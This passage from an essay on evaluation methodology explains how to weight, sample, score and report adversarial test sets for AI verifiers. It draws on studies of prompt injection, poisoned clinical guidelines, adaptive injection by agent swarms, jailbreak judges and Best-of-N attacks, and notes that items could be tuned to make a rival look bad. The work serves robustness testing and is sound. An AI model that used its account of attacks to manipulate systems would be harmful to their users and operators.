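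The lowest of several measured accuracies also tends to understate the true lowest accuracy because of sampling error. If a system's true accuracy is 80% on all four types, with 250 items of each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 77%. One compromise is to average the few worst results. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with the worst one, three and five subtasks in each part of its benchmark. Over the two worst attack types, A averages 62.5% and B 72%.

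### Splitting, merging and leaving out attack types

When types get equal shares, the weight of each attack depends on how the tester divides the attacks into types. Injection could reasonably be split into planted instructions and planted claims, since they test different abilities. The set would then have five types at 20% each, and injections would count for 40%. If A scores 50% and B scores 74% on both kinds of injection, A's overall score falls from 75% to 70% and B's stays at 74%. If the tester instead splits semantic perturbation into synonyms and word order, and each system is equally accurate on both, A gets 78% and B gets 74.8%. The tester can therefore change which system scores higher by choosing which type to split.

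A medical study shows the effect on real results. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models a patient's case and two versions of a clinical guideline, one genuine and one altered, and asked which was more trustworthy. They planned to give each model 500 pairs: 210 with safety alterations, such as a deleted allergy warning; 140 with semantic alterations, such as a reversed recommendation; 60 with injected instructions; and 90 with altered metadata, such as a fake citation.

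The reported overall accuracy is 59.4%, from 4,266 errors in 10,500 decisions. But the breakdown by type of alteration adds up to 5,616 errors in 12,002 decisions, and every category contains more decisions than the plan allows. The paper does not explain the difference. The overall figure can't be rebuilt from the breakdown, so any recalculation has to use the breakdown alone and remains provisional:

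| Category | Planned share | Decisions in the breakdown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 42% | 5,332 | 44.0% |
| Semantic | 28% | 3,198 | 52.8% |
| Injection | 12% | 1,427 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 18% | 2,045 | 75.6% |

Accuracy is 53.6% with the planned shares as weights and 57.2% with equal weights for the four categories. The study also divides these categories into ten specific alterations, and weighting those equally gives 53.8%. Equal category weights make the models look better because they reduce the influence of the safety alterations, which were the hardest to detect and are the most likely to harm a patient.

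Even so, the choice of weights made much less difference than the order of the two guidelines. The models were right 82.3% of the time when the altered version came second and 36.7% when it came first. If the altered version came first more often for one attack type than for another, that would badly distort the comparison between them, whatever the weights.

No standard list of attack types settles how a tester should divide attacks into categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks on language models from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 types. One well-known attack appeared under 29 names, while one of the 507 types covered 126 distinct attacks on images. A tester who gave every published name equal weight would count some attacks many times.

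Iyer and colleagues also arranged the attack types in a grid of 24 cells, by the attacker's target and technique, to measure how much of the grid existing benchmarks cover. Three major benchmarks covered at most six cells, or 25%. When each cell was weighted by the number of attack types in it, coverage was about 80%, because the benchmarks concentrate on the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because they think the weighted one reflects how much attention researchers give a threat rather than how important it is. That objection is fair, but the 25% figure also relies on an assumption, that all 24 cells are equally important.

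The audit's more important finding, which doesn't depend on how one counts, is that none of the six public benchmarks it examined tested attacks that disrupt a service, for example by making a model generate enormous amounts of text. An attack type missing from a test set has zero weight in the score. The four-part design also omits some attack types, including misspellings, evidence deleted by an attacker, and inputs that make a verifier slow and expensive to run, so a high score is no evidence of robustness to any of them.

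A test set can also have gaps within a type. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) proposes nine dimensions for describing prompt injections and uses them to generate new test cases. On a selection of existing cases, no attack succeeded against a recent model, with or without added defences, so all the defences looked equally good. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, and between 2.5% and 20% of the time with various defences.

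### Unequal strength and tuned items

The strength of the attacks affects a score much as their weights do. Suppose the injections are so mild that A and B both answer 98% correctly. A's equal-weight score is then 87 and B's is 80, so A's lead grows from 1 point to 7. Injections still count for a quarter of each score, but the ranking now depends only on the other three types.

Measured robustness can vary widely with the attacker's effort, even within one attack method. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget in the study. In a test set with four equally weighted attack types, that 21-point drop in one type would lower the overall score by about 5 points.

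Dai and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of a specially trained reference model, which partly corrects for differences in attack strength. This method requires a good reference model for every attack type, because a weak one would make every other system look strong.

Items tuned against one model also put that model at a disadvantage, as the synonym searches described earlier showed. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 285 MMLU questions using BAE, an attack in which a language model suggests replacement words and a search keeps those that mislead the chosen target. The figures are accuracies in percent.

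| Target of the search | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 74 | 69 | 59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52 | 60 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 64 | 47 |

Each model lost 12 to 22 points on questions tuned against it and 5 to 9 points on questions tuned against another model. Qwen came first on the original questions but second on those tuned against it. Llama would look more robust to a reader who saw only those results, while Qwen would look more robust on the questions tuned against Llama.

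The researchers also made the attack more selective by accepting an edit only if the target answered wrongly and the other two models answered correctly. With Mistral as the target, its accuracy fell by 13 points and the others' did not fall. In another experiment, they trained a language model to write paraphrases that mislead Qwen2.5 7B. The paraphrases lowered its accuracy from 81% to 71% and affected the other models much less. This method needs only the target's answers, so a company could use it to build a benchmark that makes a competitor look bad.

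Equal shares offer limited protection against items tuned to one model. If one quarter of a set used the items tuned against Qwen, Qwen would lose 13 points more than Llama on that quarter, or about 3 points more on the whole score. That is still three times the gap between A and B.

### The case for equal shares

Equal shares do have real advantages. The first is that no attack type can swamp the others just because its items are cheap to produce. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, had this problem with BELLS, a benchmark for software that screens users' requests for harmful content. It contains three kinds of disguised harmful request:

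| Kind of disguise | Requests | Share | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped in a story or role-play | 3,557 | 85.4% | 70% |
| Changed by a simple rule, such as reversing the text | 548 | 13.2% | 19% |
| Written by a program that refines its attempts | 60 | 1.4% | 11% |

If every request counted the same, the first group would almost completely determine the score. Mariaccia and colleagues therefore calculated each group's weight as 0.7 times its share of the requests plus 0.3 times one third, which lies between weighting by share and weighting equally. Each of the 60 requests in the last group now counts about nine times as much as one in the first. The value of 0.7 is a judgement call, but fully equal weights would have made the score less certain. If a system caught half of the 60, the margin of error on that group would be about 13 points, which adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty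 to the score at a weight of 11% and would add over 4 points at a weight of one third.

The BELLS score shows how unequal weights can reduce the credit for flagging everything. It gives one quarter of the weight to catching disguised harmful requests, one quarter to catching plain ones and one half to leaving harmless requests alone. Software that flagged everything would score 0.67 out of 1 with equal thirds, but it scores 0.5 with these weights. The score can still hide a serious failure. A product called LLM Guard missed nearly all of the plain harmful requests but scored 0.70, because it caught about 80% of the disguised ones and never flagged a harmless request.

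Equal shares also give a reasonably precise accuracy for every type. With 250 items per type, the margin of error for system A's accuracy on each type is about 4 to 6 points. With 850 rewordings and 50 items of each other type, the margin for injections would be about 14 points, too wide to reveal most weaknesses.

Testers often don't know what mix of attacks a system will face. Weighting the attack types equally is then a reasonable starting point, but it is still an assumption about the mix. Using equal numbers of items for each type has a stronger justification, because readers can apply their own weights to the results later. A reader's result would be least precise if all the weight went to the type with the largest margin of error, and equal numbers keep that margin as small as possible if accuracies are roughly similar across types.

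### Sampling equally without weighting equally

The number of items of each type and the weight of each type are therefore separate decisions. A tester can collect 250 of each and then give injections a weight of 0.6, by calculating the four accuracies first and putting them into the formula for *S*. This removes the distortion from an unsuitable mix, but it makes the score less precise. For a partitioned set, the variance of the score is:

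Var(*S*) = the sum over attack types of *w*<sub>k</sub>² × *a*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>k</sub>) / *n*<sub>k</sub>

Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of items of type *k*. In a crossed set, the versions of each source item are related, so the formula needs extra terms for the correlations. The formula squares the weights, so a heavily weighted type with few items can account for most of the uncertainty. With equal numbers of items per type and weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, injections contribute 92% of the variance in A's score.

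A tester who knows the weights in advance can choose the numbers to suit them. Adding one item to a type reduces the variance by roughly *w*<sub>k</sub>²*a*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>k</sub>)/*n*<sub>k</sub>². If this figure is larger for one type than for another, moving an item to the first type improves the score's precision. The best allocation is the one where the figures are equal, which gives:

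*n*<sub>k</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>k</sub> × √(*a*<sub>k</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>k</sub>))

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this rule and contrasts it with proportional allocation, in which the number of items depends only on the weights. Statisticians call the rule Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which applies it to testing AI models, traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The square root is largest when accuracy is 50%, because results then vary most between items.

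These are three ways to divide 1,000 items when testing system A with the second set of weights:

| Allocation | Semantic perturbation | Injection | Name obfuscation | Spliced evidence | Margin of error on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 3.9 points |
| Proportional to weight | 100 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 2.8 points |
| Neyman | 67 | 675 | 161 | 97 | 2.8 points |

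A set with equal shares would need almost 2,000 items to match the precision of proportional or Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation is barely better than proportional allocation here, and it is harder to use because it depends on accuracies that the tester doesn't yet know and that differ between systems. For system B, the best numbers of items would be about 94, 599, 204 and 102, which is close to proportional. A tester who knows the weights and wants to compare several systems can use proportional allocation.

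Information about variability can help more when items differ widely in difficulty. To estimate a larger model's accuracy from a limited number of questions, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided the questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, into five groups according to how uncertain a small model was about them. Sampling the groups equally reduced the squared error to 90.9% of that from simple random sampling, and sampling them in proportion to their size reduced it to 91.4%. Using the small model's uncertainty to approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7%.

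Both unequal allocations in the table for system A measure some attack types less precisely. With only 67 semantic perturbations, the margin of error on A's accuracy for that type would be about 7 points instead of 4. Equal numbers are therefore better for finding a system's weaknesses, and proportional numbers are better for estimating its accuracy under a known mix of attacks. Either way, the tester should fix the weights before running any system, because someone who had already seen the results for A and B could choose weights that put either one ahead.

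## How to report the results

A report on the 1,000-item set should show how the system did before each attack, how many drafts the tester rejected, and how much of each difference could be due to chance. The sample report below, for an invented verifier called System C, uses a partitioned set for the main results and a small crossed supplement for worst-case accuracy.

### A sample report

| Attack type | Generated | Valid | Kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points (95% interval) |
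|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic perturbation | 378 | 263 | 250 | 94.0% | 86.0% | 8.0 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Injection | 264 | 252 | 250 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 26.0 (20.0 to 32.0) |
| Name obfuscation | 328 | 261 | 250 | 90.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 (7.1 to 16.9) |
| Spliced evidence | 445 | 268 | 250 | 84.0% | 70.0% | 14.0 (8.6 to 19.4) |
| All | 1,415 | 1,044 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 15.0 (12.4 to 17.6) |

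| Summary measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score with equal weights | 75.0% | 72.4% to 77.6% |
| Score with weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 70.8% | 67.1% to 74.5% |
| Lowest accuracy on any type (injection) | 66.0% | 59.9% to 71.6% |
| Worst-case accuracy (100 source items, all four attacks) | 41.0% | 31.9% to 50.8% |

The second score uses the weights suggested earlier for systems that, like System C, read open web pages. The tester fixed these weights in advance.

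Accuracy under attack is 16 points lower for splices than for semantic perturbations, but most of that gap existed before the attacks. The drops in accuracy differ by only 6 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so there is little evidence that splicing does more damage to this system. Injection clearly does the most damage. A full report would also split the injection results into planted instructions and planted claims, though with 125 items each, the margins of error would be about 8 points.

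### Margins of error

For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent items, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 80% accuracy, this is 2.5 points for 1,000 items, 5 points for 250 and 10 points for 60. A set that measures overall accuracy well can therefore give only a very rough estimate for a subgroup, such as the most severe aliases.

The approximation also gets worse in small groups and near 0% or 100%. If a system answers all 60 items in a group correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the system never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that these "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

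An *exact interval*, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the approximation. It excludes a true accuracy only if that accuracy would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or one at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. For 60 correct answers out of 60, it runs from 94.0% to 100%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses this interval to show how little can be concluded from a typical safety dataset. In its example, 75 successes in 150 attempts give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%.

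Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals. The Wilson interval is a better approximation that stays within 0–100%, and the sample report uses it for the last two summary measures. The choice of interval matters little in the middle of the range. For 75 out of 150, the Wilson interval is 42.1% to 57.9%.

### Paired comparisons and related items

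The drop compares each perturbed item with its own clean version, so its interval should use the individual changes. If *b* right answers became wrong and *r* wrong answers became right, the margin is:

1.96 × √(*b* + *r* − (*b* − *r*)²/*n*) / *n*

For semantic perturbation, *b* = 24 and *r* = 4, which gives 4.0 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from unrelated samples would give 5.2. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 4 if each of the 28 changes were equally likely to go in either direction. That probability is about 2 in 10,000, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

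The same method works for comparing two systems on the same items. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the extra precision requires no new data. He recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the systems' scores.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change between runs even without an attack. Running the clean items twice shows how many. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check that compares two samples from the same model. The tester can also average several answers per item, which in Miller's worked example reduces the variance of the score by a third with two answers and by half with four. Miller advises against turning the randomness down for this purpose because that changes the system under test.

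The 400 answers in the crossed supplement come from only 100 source items, so the intervals must allow for this grouping. A simple way is to draw 100 source items at random with replacement, keep all four versions of each, recalculate the score and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Items that share a passage should also be resampled together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he didn't. With only a few groups, even corrected intervals can be too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every size.

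### Several comparisons at once

A tester who compares two equally good systems on four attack types, using a 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of finding at least one false difference. Holm's method corrects for this. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. With *p*-values of 0.001, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the first two differences are significant, although the third would also have been significant if tested alone.

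In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied the correction to published MMLU scores for nine models, which allow 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including the 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A paired test might have confirmed some of those gaps, but it requires the result for every item, and Chandrahas had only the overall scores. This is a good reason to publish per-item results.

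### Which items count in the success rate

The usual attack success rate, which leaves out items that the system first got wrong, works well for a single system. But it gives each system its own test set, and the weaker system's set tends to be easier. Suppose that two systems face the same 250 perturbed items, and that System E's 150 correct clean answers are all on items that System D also got right:

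| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 240 | 150 |
| Of those, wrong after the attack | 60 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 25% | 20% |
| Attack success rate on the 150 shared items | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy under attack | 72.8% | 50.0% |

On the items that both systems answered correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded against E twice as often as against D. E looks more robust by the usual success rate only because D's rate includes 90 harder items that E got wrong before the attack. The attack succeeded against D on half of those items.

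*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers, uses a different denominator, the total number of items in the dataset. If all wrong answers after the attack count as successes, the rates become 27.2% for D and 50.0% for E. A reader who doesn't know the denominator can't tell which system did better.

Comparing systems only on the items they all answer correctly without an attack is fair for two systems, but with ten, that set may shrink to the easiest items. The safest main result is accuracy under attack on all items, reported next to clean accuracy. Any attack success rate should come with its numerator and denominator.

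### When a model marks the answers

A simple program can score a verifier that outputs only a label. If the verifier writes a paragraph, or the tester wants to know whether it followed a planted instruction, many testers use another language model to judge the output, and that model's mistakes then affect the score.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) audited such judges on attempts to make four open-weight models produce harmful content. People labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437, about 22%, were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time. Many of their scores were close to that, and accuracy depended on both the attack and the attacked model. On plain harmful requests, one judge was right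 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These errors changed the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a harmless output. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision (the fraction of flagged outputs that were really harmful) made it the weakest.

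The audit probably makes judges look worse than they are on ordinary outputs. It left out everything the first judge passed as safe, including the plain refusals that are easy to classify. For the same reason, it can't measure how many successful attacks that judge missed, and multiplying by precision doesn't correct for those misses. Reading a verdict on a bridge is also easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

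Even a good judge can distort a comparison if its error rate differs by attack type. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the fraction of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the fraction of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the system's true accuracy is *θ*, the judge will on average report:

*p* = *q*<sub>1</sub>*θ* + (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives the correction:

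*θ* = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Suppose a system is 80% accurate on both semantic perturbations and injections. The judge has *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.95 for both, but *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.95 for semantic perturbations and only 0.60 for injections, perhaps because the system's explanations repeat the planted text and mislead the judge too. The reported accuracies are then 77% for semantic perturbations and 84% for injections. Correcting each with its own error rates gives 80%. Correcting the injection result with the error rates for semantic perturbations gives 88%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 84%.

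Each attack type therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, which is expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.7, in which an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test items. Four attack types would need about 800.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is poor, because its denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is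 too wide to be useful. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimate.

Judge errors can affect comparisons even between leading models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge scored them at about 87.5% and 78.9%, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.004). Human checking gave 92% and 90%, which was not a significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for any new attack or defence. For a verifier, requiring a label in a fixed format is usually better than using a judge.

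### What another team needs to rebuild the set

Small differences in set-up can change a result as much as a real improvement would. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, numerical precision and character filter. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time, and 47% without the system prompt. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best known result. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

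For the sample set, the disclosures would include:

| Subject | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Sources | Dataset and version, identifiers of all 1,500 source items, retrieval dates of the passages |
| Generator | Model or program and its version, full prompts, settings, random seed |
| Edit budgets | For example, at most two replaced words per claim, or one planted sentence of up to 20 words |
| Quotas | 250 items per type, half supported and half refuted, with the mix of mild and severe items |
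| Rejects | The 371 invalid drafts with reasons, and the 44 valid ones removed at random |
| Annotators | Number per item, instructions, what they could see, and agreement for each attack type |
| Models used while tuning | Every model that the tester searched against or used to filter items |
| System under test | Version, date, prompt, number of answers per item, and how refusals count |
| Analysis | Weights, tests and exclusions, and whether the tester fixed them in advance |

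Testers are most likely to leave out of the report which models they used while tuning the items, because tuning happens before the official test. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the items put one system at a disadvantage.

Teams that lack the resources to run the full set will run part of it. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 prompts, often with no explanation of how the researchers picked them. The tester can prevent this by publishing a fixed subset, such as 50 items of each type.

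### Official guidance

No official standard yet covers a set like this one. The closest is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026). That document tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change to the test procedure and its effect on the results. But it excludes adversarial testing, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results, which are the main difficulties here.

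In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and separate the sources of variation in a score. These models would suit a crossed set, where items and attack types both affect the result. A second NIST draft, from August 2026, describes how organisations can design their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft is meant to replace reliance on one-size-fits-all tests. The Canadian government's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out disclosure principles for all kinds of evaluation.

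Miller's format is a good model for laying out results. It gives the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions, and puts the standard error in brackets under each score. Fiedler's checklist adds the judge's error rates and how the tester measured them.

### Publishing the items or keeping some hidden

Publishing every item lets other researchers find wrong labels, try other weights and test new systems. It also lets developers train on the items, deliberately or by accident. If they do, a high score may mean only that the system has seen the attacks before. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has gone further, with a testing programme that runs models on hidden data in a closed environment. The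 programme's first tests cover image analysis.

Keeping test items secret does more harm when the items are adversarial, because so many adversarial items turn out to be faulty. If outsiders can't see the splices, they have to trust that the labels are right.

A reasonable compromise is to publish 700 items and hide 300, with equal shares of each attack type in both parts and all versions of a source item in the same part. An independent team should check the hidden labels. A system that does much better on the public part has probably seen those items or been tuned to them, but at 80% accuracy a gap of less than about 5 points could be due to chance. With 75 hidden items per attack type, the margin of error for each type would be about 9 points, so the hidden part is mainly a check on the overall score.

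Hidden items don't stay hidden forever, because testing a commercial system over the internet sends its developer the text of every item, though not the labels. The tester should date each hidden part, record which companies have received it, and replace it from time to time with new items built to the same quotas.
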